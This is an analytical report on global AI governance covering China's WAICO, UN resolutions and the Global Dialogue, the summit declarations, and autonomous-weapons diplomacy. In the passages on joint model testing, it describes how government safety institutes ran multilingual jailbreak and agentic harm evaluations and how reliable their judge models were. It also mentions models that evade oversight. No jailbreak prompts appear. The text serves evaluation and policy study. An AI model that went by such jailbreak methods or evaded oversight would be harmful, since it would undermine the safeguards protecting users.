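Some critics see WAICO as a Chinese instrument. One is Michael Caster, head of the Global China programme at ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, he argues that WAICO can be useful to China without replacing other bodies. It only needs to train officials and coordinate standards, because members may then promote Chinese approaches in more influential forums. He is particularly worried about China's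 idea of cyber sovereignty, which in his view legitimises state control of information.

Caster's mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require China to pressure anyone. Singapore's framework shaped the ASEAN guide largely because it was ready to borrow. China has far more finished standards than most WAICO founders, and a small secretariat that had to draft a rule on generative AI might well start from one of TC260's standards. The draft could then include both useful tests for dangerous behaviour and questions designed to enforce political censorship, and members would have to separate the two.

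The voting rule is the best reply to the stronger charge, that Beijing will dictate the rules. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have policies of their own and could help to block a Chinese proposal. Membership also has not stopped Kazakhstan from working with the United States. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reported that the country's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026. He signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. But Caster is concerned about gradual influence, which a formal right to vote no does not remove. He also concedes that China's bid for leadership is still mostly an aspiration.

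Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks that reading WAICO mainly as a body that sets norms may be the wrong starting point. On the evidence available in August, she saw it mostly as a way to group AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. China's promises support her view. Xi pledged 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries over five years, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or about eight per country if China spread them evenly over 130 countries. The places could help a small regulator train its first specialists, but they would do little for a country that lacks computing power.

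The training places are also not reserved for members. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, reports that China plans to provide them through cooperation centres in ASEAN, the African Union, the SCO and BRICS. Egypt or India could benefit through BRICS without joining WAICO. States that joined mainly for this training therefore gained little by signing, unless they expect China to favour members later. Calling WAICO a "container" may also be too generous for now, because much of the aid is to go through older groups.

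Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through models and infrastructure than through WAICO's documents. Suppose a ministry in Laos adapts a Chinese open-weight model to answer citizens' questions. The model may avoid some political topics because its developer trained it to pass China's regulatory tests, and the ministry may not notice or may not know how to undo this. But the ministry could download the model without belonging to WAICO. Chatham House cites nearly one billion cumulative downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which are better evidence of the models' appeal than of WAICO's influence.

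Supporters describe WAICO as a response to exclusion. Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI". UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, told the conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023, but this describes its origin and doesn't endorse everything it may do. Magliveras, who is scathing about the UN's slow progress on AI, is not surprised that newcomers would try to take over the UN's role.

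Kazakhstan and Russia, both founding members, had their own reasons for joining China's project. Madiyev said that states now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for the chance to help write international rules. Kazakhstan hopes to narrow a technological gap. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that joining would help to promote Russian products in foreign markets, and Russia hopes to sell to countries that lag behind in technology.

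Exclusion helps explain why states would want to join WAICO, but is less useful for predicting what they will get. Magliveras mentions no promised quantity of chips, computing time or money. Blablová adds that rapid changes in US policy on foreign access to advanced models may make China look like the steadier partner. Yet Chatham House also notes reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreign users should be able to download their models' weights. If China restricted downloads but exempted WAICO members, members would have access that outsiders could not easily get. No such exemption has been announced, and restrictions without one would also reduce what China can offer members.

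China's sharing of AI models also has a commercial limit. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, argues in the CEIAS collection that open weights help Chinese models spread but leave their developers unable to charge much for them. If those companies run short of money, they may release fewer open models, and a country that built its public services on free Chinese models would have to pay for a replacement or keep using an ageing one.

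Blablová's reading fits the record up to November best, because training and cooperation projects are more visible than any new rule. The first standards the Council adopts would be a much better test of Caster's reading. His warning would look well founded if they repeated TC260's political content requirements, and less so if they covered only technical dangers, such as a model helping someone attack a computer network.

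Blablová also sees a way for WAICO to improve safety. She cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. Many founding members are likely to use those models. They could ask the secretariat to run the same jailbreak test on each model in Swahili, Indonesian and Portuguese and publish the results. If members then required models to pass before public agencies bought them, WAICO would reach step 3. China's developers might dislike the early scores, but a test that foreign buyers trusted would help them sell their better models.

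## The United Nations, the AI summits and joint testing of models

A network of government institutes has already run the kind of multilingual safety test that WAICO's secretariat could run. In early 2025, it published tests of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea took part, but China and India did not. The network has ten members, whereas the United Nations has 193 and the latest AI summit declaration has 91 endorsers. At the UN and the summits, governments have agreed that poorer countries need help with AI, but not on what a safe model has to do.

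### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024. The United States led the work on the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China led the work on the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on capacity-building. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China tabled its text with a core group of other states and that the Assembly adopted it by consensus. The Assembly had also adopted the American text by consensus.

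The American resolution deals more with safety. It encourages governments to promote the testing of AI systems before deployment and to make it easier for outsiders to report weaknesses. It also calls on states to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in line with international human rights law. The Chinese resolution is mainly about training, shared knowledge and help for developing countries. It also asks for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's objections to American export controls.

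The American resolution had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China, and the Chinese one had more than 140, including the United States. The two countries could support each other's texts partly because resolutions of this kind are recommendations. They did not require the United States to change its export rules or China to open its models to foreign testers. Both texts are at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth.

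### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only civilian AI.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so China and the United States can have at most two each. The Panel publishes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. If the Panel concluded that a type of model was too dangerous to release, it could publish the evidence but could not tell governments to ban the model.

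The Dialogue is an annual meeting of one or two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs, an ambassador from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary of the discussion. Governments do not have to negotiate the text line by line, as BRICS members do, but the summary places no duties on them. The second session's co-chairs must also consult governments to find common ground on priority issues before the UN reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

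### What the first session produced

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, among more than 3,000 participants. In April, the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries at the UN, had asked for travel support for its members' delegates. Resolution 79/325 leaves such support to voluntary donors.

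In a preliminary report presented in Geneva, the Panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

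UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* outlines four areas of emerging convergence reported by the Dialogue's co-chairs, who were from El Salvador and Estonia. Participants broadly agreed that AI is promising if people weigh its risks, that gaps in computing power and skills need investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. The outline has no separate area for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", although it was one of the meeting's four themes. Civil society groups had asked for much firmer language in the summary, including prohibitions on, among other things, social scoring and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

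The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help explain the emphasis. Governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

### What developing countries asked for

Uruguay spoke in Geneva for the Group of 77 and China. In that statement, the Group of 77 (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and made four requests:

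1. Capacity-building should become a permanent part of international cooperation and should support regulators and universities as well as training courses.
2. Governments should put voluntary financing for it into operation.
3. The Dialogue should connect discussion with practical partnerships.
4. The Panel, the Dialogue and the UN's agencies should work together more closely.

In the statement, the group also supported transparency, human oversight and safeguards against bias, but added that countries need concrete help to carry these out. It did not ask for a common test, a duty to report accidents or a limit on what developers may build. Leaving these out suits the many members that still lack trained regulators. But the group also wanted full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", wording that would make it easier for any member, including one with frontier developers,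 to refuse inspections later.

The China–Zambia Group of Friends makes similar requests. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom, attended the group's first meeting in December 2024. Attendance is a weak sign of support, since a government may send a diplomat only to observe. In May 2025, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told a meeting of the group that China would protect developing countries' right to develop and use AI "on an equal footing", according to China Daily. A year later, Zambia's ambassador, Chola Milambo, asked for inclusive AI engagement "anchored in national priorities", according to *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), published by Zambia's Mission to the UN. These requests are compatible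 with safety but would not require developers to test anything.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits are the most direct way to compare breadth and depth, because governments have adopted texts at four of them and the number of endorsers has roughly tripled.

| Text | Endorsers | Non-Western states | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and others; also Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models; developers responsible for testing |
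| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Only Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Support for safety institutes and cooperation among them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Most of the Bletchley group, without China or Brazil | Models that evade oversight or help with weapons; work on risk thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | China and Brazil again, with India, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Senegal and others | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI as one aim among several |
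| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 states and organisations | China, India, Brazil, Russia, Iran, Cuba, Ethiopia and many others | Security in general terms; voluntary measures led by industry |

The Seoul ministers went furthest, agreeing to work on thresholds (the points at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk unless the risk was mitigated). Such thresholds could have become the basis for a common test, but the Paris statement did not include any.

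The New Delhi text is the least specific about danger. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". The endorsers recognised the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", as well as a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that countries may choose to use. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) noted that both the United States and China endorsed the text, and judged that the week produced few binding commitments.

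IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined the first 88 endorsers within days of the summit. Such late additions are a reason not to read much into a country's absence. Nigeria endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts but is not on India's list. South Africa is not on the list either, and seven months later it asked BRICS for mandatory incident reporting.

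The record fits the prediction that commitments become shallower as membership grows, but membership was not the only thing that changed. The Bletchley and Seoul ministerial texts had almost the same number of endorsers, yet the Seoul text was more demanding. After the US administration changed, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to endorse the Paris statement, the UK partly because it thought the statement did not adequately address national security. In 2026, the Trump administration accepted a text that relied on voluntary action by industry. The US government, with several of the world's leading developers in its country, was therefore probably as much of an obstacle to strong wording as the dozens of new endorsers.

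Comparing texts from the same summit is fairer, because the host and date are the same. In Seoul, 28 governments and organisations adopted the ministerial statement, while a group of 11 signed a separate statement of intent on safety science, which led to the network of institutes. The larger group's work on thresholds faded, but members of the smaller group went on to build and run tests. This is better evidence for the prediction, though it isn't conclusive, because the smaller group consisted mostly of American allies who already trusted one another.

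### The network of institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that researches the risks of advanced AI and tests models. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists its initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement but are not listed separately. In September 2024, the United States announced that Kenya would be the final member at that stage.

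The founding statement is at step 1, because it only says that cooperation "may include" exchanging or jointly developing tests. The institutes have since done more than they promised. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three published joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025 and an exercise on AI agents in July 2025. The paper found no later exercise. The network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025.

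### One joint test from start to finish

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test, which Singapore led. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English, and whether a second model can grade the answers reliably.

The institutes started with 699 prompts from public collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some were harmless, so that a model could not do well by refusing everything. The institutes then translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using human translators or machine translations that native speakers checked. Some translated sets were incomplete. Canada's Cantonese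 set, for example, covered only privacy and intellectual property.

Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. A third model, the judge, marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and as a refusal or not. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and not help with the harm in question. Human annotators from the institutes then marked the answers, using a guide that Singapore had written. Where the human and model marks differed, the human mark counted.

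On average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, but the published results do not show which model was which. Most languages scored below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percent. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of them. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and 14 percent below for the other.

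The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9 percent of answers, followed by Telugu at 15.0 percent and Mandarin at 10.6 percent. These rates are large compared with the gap of 11.4 percentage points between the two models. A regulator that relied on the judge alone in Japanese could have ranked the two models the wrong way round if the judge's mistakes had favoured the weaker one.

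The judge and the human annotator disagreed most often when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a caution, while the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

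Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect judge, because countries differ on what is harmful. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but marked the answers by the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts about misuse no longer made sense. The institutes reported results from a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. Vij and colleagues treat the scores as indicative and put more weight on what they learned about method.

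### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In the July 2025 exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent passed a malicious task by refusing it but failed a harmless task if it refused. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools that the agents needed.

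Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises, although its staff co-authored two of the reports. They conclude that taking part in a test does not give an institute the authority or the means to run one on its own terms. If Kenya's regulator wanted to repeat the fraud tasks on a new model, it would need computing power, access to the model and perhaps Singapore's help.

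Lack of money does not fully explain this division of labour, because Adan and colleagues also found no record of Canada running a model. They point out that no one can tell from the documents whether either country chose its role. Sharing out the work is also efficient, since ten institutes do not all need to run the same prompts, but it reduces quality. In the agent exercise, the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes that knew such languages best had little control over how the judges worked.

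### China and India outside the network

Neither China nor India belongs to the network, although the institutes have tested models in Mandarin, Telugu and Hindi. In 2024, CSIS described the network as an opportunity to extend American leadership in AI governance, so it would have been surprising if China had been invited or had wanted to join.

China has instead set up its own bodies. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. In July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing skills and resources. If both groups published their test questions, researchers could run the two sets on the same models and see where the results differ. Otherwise,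 a developer's model might pass one group's tests and fail the other's, and buyers would have little basis for deciding which result to trust.

India announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but has stayed outside the network. That fits its general reluctance to side with either an American or a Chinese project, though the institute may also have been too new to join the early exercises. India can still use the results because Singapore's institute added the multilingual prompts and scoring measures to Moonshot, its open-source testing software. Indian researchers could correct the Telugu translations and rerun the test without India joining the network.

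### Legitimacy and results

The argument for the UN starts from the principle that people who will live under a rule should have a say in making it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, applied this principle to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that took part in none of them. The Group of 77 likewise calls the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum". The network falls well short of this standard because Kenya is its only African member.

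The usual reply is that the UN has legitimacy but cannot produce tests or enforce limits, and its record on AI so far supports this. The Panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends in a summary, and under resolution 79/325 the secretariat must work within existing resources. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting at which policy specialists doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. The specialists also noted that the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

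The International Atomic Energy Agency, part of the wider UN system, inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states have accepted. UN members could negotiate something similar for AI. They have not done so because powerful governments object to central control and many others have more urgent needs. The joint testing network cannot enforce anything either. Its published scores do not name the models, so a buyer could not use them to avoid the weaker one, and no member has promised to keep a failing model off the market.

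One speaker at the July meeting thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. For example, a UN agency could pay specialists in Nigeria and Bangladesh to adapt the network's prompts into Hausa and Bengali and to mark the answers. This would meet part of the Group of 77's first request and extend the tests to languages not yet covered. Those specialists would also need some say over which harms to test for, or they would be in the same position as Kenya. The co-chairs of the New York session could raise the idea when they consult governments on priorities.

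## Military AI

The UN's Panel and Dialogue, the BRICS statement from Rio and WAICO's founding agreement all leave out military uses of AI. Governments discuss those uses in other forums, where they divide differently. In December 2024, Russia voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China and India abstained. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan voted in favour, as did most of the states that later founded WAICO.

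### Three sets of talks

Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous. Military AI also includes software that suggests targets to a commander or predicts which trucks will break down.

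Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol could do the same for autonomous weapons, but the parties decide by consensus, so any party can block it.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote. It has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024 it began a second series, on military AI in general, with resolution 79/239. A year later it adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

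The third set of talks is a series of summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña in Spain. Governments can choose whether to endorse a summit's text, as they can at the civilian AI summits.

### The 2026 review conference

The Geneva talks made unusual progress in September 2026, when a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported an agreement by 128 countries, which would include China, India and Russia. The experts did not settle whether the rules would be binding, and that question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met for five days and ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

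Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing treaty negotiations, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

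The compromise gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The result could be a protocol, a political declaration or nothing, whereas a mandate to negotiate a protocol would have committed the parties to aim for law. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement" and says a binding instrument is still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the outcome a missed opportunity. It is at step 1 on the four-step scale of depth, because the parties can fulfil the mandate by continuing to meet.

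Supporters of a treaty have a way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference open to any state. If most of the nearly 100 governments that want binding rules are parties to the convention, there are enough of them to call one. They may not have done so because a conference called over the objections of Russia and the United States would probably produce a treaty that neither would join.

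### How eleven states voted

The table shows the votes of eleven large or influential non-Western states. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. The first column of votes is from the full Assembly and the other two are from the committee. For resolution 80/57, the entries cover six introductory paragraphs on which the committee voted separately.

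| State | 79/62, autonomous weapons, 2024 | 80/57, autonomous weapons, 2025 (six paragraphs) | 80/58, military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained on all six | In favour |
| Russia | Against | Against two, abstained on four | Against |
| India | Abstained | In favour of five, abstained on one | In favour |
| Brazil | In favour | In favour; a main sponsor | In favour; co-sponsor |
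| South Africa | In favour | In favour | In favour |
| Indonesia | In favour | In favour | In favour; co-sponsor |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained on all six | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained on all six | Abstained |
| UAE | In favour | In favour | No vote recorded |
| Pakistan | In favour | In favour | In favour; co-sponsor |
| Egypt | In favour | In favour of five, no vote on one | In favour |

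In 2024, the full UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). In 2025, it adopted resolution 80/57 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee*, 2025).

BRICS was far more divided on autonomous weapons than the UN as a whole. Six of its eleven members voted for resolution 79/62 (the five in the table and Ethiopia), four abstained and Russia voted against. The states that later founded WAICO were much closer to the UN average. Of the 37 founders whose names are known, 30 (81 percent) voted in favour, compared with 86 percent of all UN members. Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela, all WAICO founders friendly with Moscow, co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous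 weapons, although Russia voted against or abstained on each of the six paragraphs in the table.

The closest partners in civilian AI governance often disagreed most on military AI. The committee voted separately on fourteen paragraphs of resolution 80/58. China supported all of them and Russia supported none, voting the same way as the United States on seven. The United States also split from its partners. South Korea, which has since joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative, drafted the resolution with the Netherlands, and Japan and Singapore co-sponsored it. The United States voted against it, though it had not opposed the similar resolution 79/239 a year earlier, when only Russia and North Korea voted against.

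Resolution 80/23 had much less support. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command nuclear weapons, the United Nations reported. Xi and Biden had promised each other broadly the same thing in 2024, but the vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France all requested votes on the text or parts of it, which prevented its adoption by consensus. The demand applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", so a government could support human control and still object to the reference to disarmament.

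Some states changed their votes from year to year. India, Belarus, Mali and Niger joined Russia in voting against the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, while China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained, the United Nations reported. In 2024, the UAE, Mali and Niger voted in favour and India abstained. India then voted for the 2025 text. Because these four states changed position within two years, the first vote was an unreliable guide to which states would form a bloc.

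India's position had changed less than its votes suggest. In *India’s Explanation of Vote* (2025), the Permanent Mission of India to the UN thanked the sponsors for their efforts to accommodate India's concerns and repeated that the talks belonged in Geneva. The sponsors had moved at least part of the way towards India. Broad support for a resolution may therefore mean that its sponsors removed what doubtful states disliked.

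### Three positions on new law

Governments that want a treaty usually propose prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also takes this approach, and would prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people. Under its proposal, a drone that searches a town for people who fit a target profile would be illegal, but a system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship could remain legal, perhaps with limits on where and for how long it may operate.

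Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013. Its government worries about India's larger arms budget, and a ban would limit competition in an expensive area. Egypt has argued from principle, and its representative said after the 2023 UN vote that an algorithm must not have full control over decisions to kill or harm people.

Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern military AI. The laws of war already require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whatever the weapon. Using a weapon that cannot meet those requirements is unlawful, so on this view a new treaty would add little and might prohibit weapons more accurate than soldiers.

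The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a commander being able to predict what the weapon will do. To judge whether an attack is proportionate, an officer has to weigh the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians. An officer who releases a drone that may strike any armoured vehicle within 50 square kilometres over the next six hours cannot know whether a school bus will be next to the vehicle when the drone finds it. Existing law requires the judgement but does not specify how large an area or how long a period is too much, and a treaty could set those limits.

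India mainly argues that talks on autonomous weapons should take place under the Geneva convention. The convention includes the states that make these weapons, and India says talks there can balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns. A treaty written elsewhere might bind only governments that had no plans to build autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so any government that wants no treaty can block one. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the countries that had used the consensus rule to block treaty talks.

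The arguments about law and forum can also reinforce each other. A government that thinks existing law is enough has good reason to insist on negotiating in Geneva, because it can block new law there without winning a vote.

China's position does not fully match any of these. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons as lethal ones that operate with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances and learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be recalled would fall outside that definition. Signing such a ban would therefore require China to give up very little, which may explain why it sounds more favourable to a treaty than its abstentions suggest.

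### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on military AI and also sponsor the UN resolutions on the subject. Fewer governments endorsed the text from the third summit than endorsed either of the first two.

| Summit and text | Endorsers | China | United States | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023: Call to Action | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | Responsible use; national strategies and principles |
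| Seoul, September 2024: Blueprint for Action | 61 states | No | Yes | Human responsibility; human control over nuclear decisions |
| A Coruña, February 2026: Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 states present | No | No | Clear chains of command, testing, training, sharing information on oversight |

Russia was absent from the first summit because the Dutch hosts had not invited it. India attended the first two summits but endorsed neither text. All three texts are voluntary and at step 1, because even the A Coruña text only encourages governments to share information.

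The texts became more practical as the number of endorsers fell, which fits the prediction that demanding commitments attract fewer states. But even the last text required little, and a government could have endorsed it without changing any of its weapons. The American refusal came after a change of administration and resembles US votes at the UN in 2025, so politics in Washington probably explains it better than the wording does.

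China's behaviour is harder to explain by the content of the texts. It declined to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2025, China voted for the UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by the hosts of the first two summits. China often says that the UN should lead on AI, so it may object mainly to negotiating at meetings that American allies organise. The resolution may also have been easy to support, since it mainly set up informal exchanges in Geneva.

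### Regional campaigns for a treaty

Latin American and African governments have campaigned for a treaty without waiting for China or Russia. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a conference in Belén, where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration that September in Trinidad and Tobago. In April 2024, members of the Economic Community of West African States met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and also called for binding rules.

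These groups were informal, and their texts are at step 1 because the governments promised to seek prohibitions rather than to observe any. But the governments asked for more than BRICS has on civilian AI, and several followed up at the UN. Costa Rica and Sierra Leone, the hosts in Belén and Freetown, were among the eleven main sponsors of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Trinidad and Tobago co-sponsored it.

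States in each region also mostly voted together on resolution 79/62. Thirty of the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states voted in favour, Nicaragua abstained, and Dominica and Venezuela did not vote. Of the 15 states then in the Economic Community of West African States, 14 voted in favour and Benin did not vote. Most of these supporters might have backed the resolution without any conference, since many states elsewhere did too. Sponsoring a resolution is a better sign of commitment than voting for it because sponsorship takes diplomats' time and can annoy a larger partner.

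Most of these governments have no autonomous weapons programme, so the cost model from the literature on treaties would explain their support for a ban by how little they would have to give up. Sierra Leone would gain protection from weapons it could not afford to match. Its position can still be sincere, as small states have good reason to fear such weapons. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could also obtain them. But the campaigns can achieve only a limited amount alone, because a treaty among these states would leave out many of the main producers.

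Those who argue that a weapons treaty can work without the major military powers usually cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined it, yet production and trade fell sharply and most governments destroyed their stocks. Compliance would be harder to check for autonomous weapons. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that requires a person to approve each strike. A regional treaty could still help by banning the purchase of drones without a secure approval function. If West African governments adopted such a ban, a manufacturer that wanted their business would have to build the function in.

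### Do military interests break coalitions?

The European Union is good evidence that states can agree on demanding rules for civilian AI and still disagree about autonomous weapons. Its members are bound by the same law on civilian AI. But when Austria put forward the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained, as did Ukraine, which is not a member. These governments fear a Russian attack and may want autonomous weapons to make up for smaller armies. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the mine ban treaty.

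BRICS had no comparable agreement to break, since its members had promised one another almost nothing on civilian AI. China and India were disputing their border, and Iran and Saudi Arabia were rivals, long before any of them discussed AI. On this view, the issue of weapons only exposed differences that the members could ignore in a civilian text that committed them to little.

It is fairer to compare the two civilian AI resolutions of 2024 with resolution 80/58 on military AI, because all three require very little of governments. The Assembly adopted the civilian resolutions by consensus, but Russia voted against 80/58, and Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. The move from civilian to military AI therefore seems to have lost the support of three of the eleven BRICS members. The comparison is imperfect because a government may let a text pass by consensus without liking it, and relations between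 the major powers worsened in the meantime.

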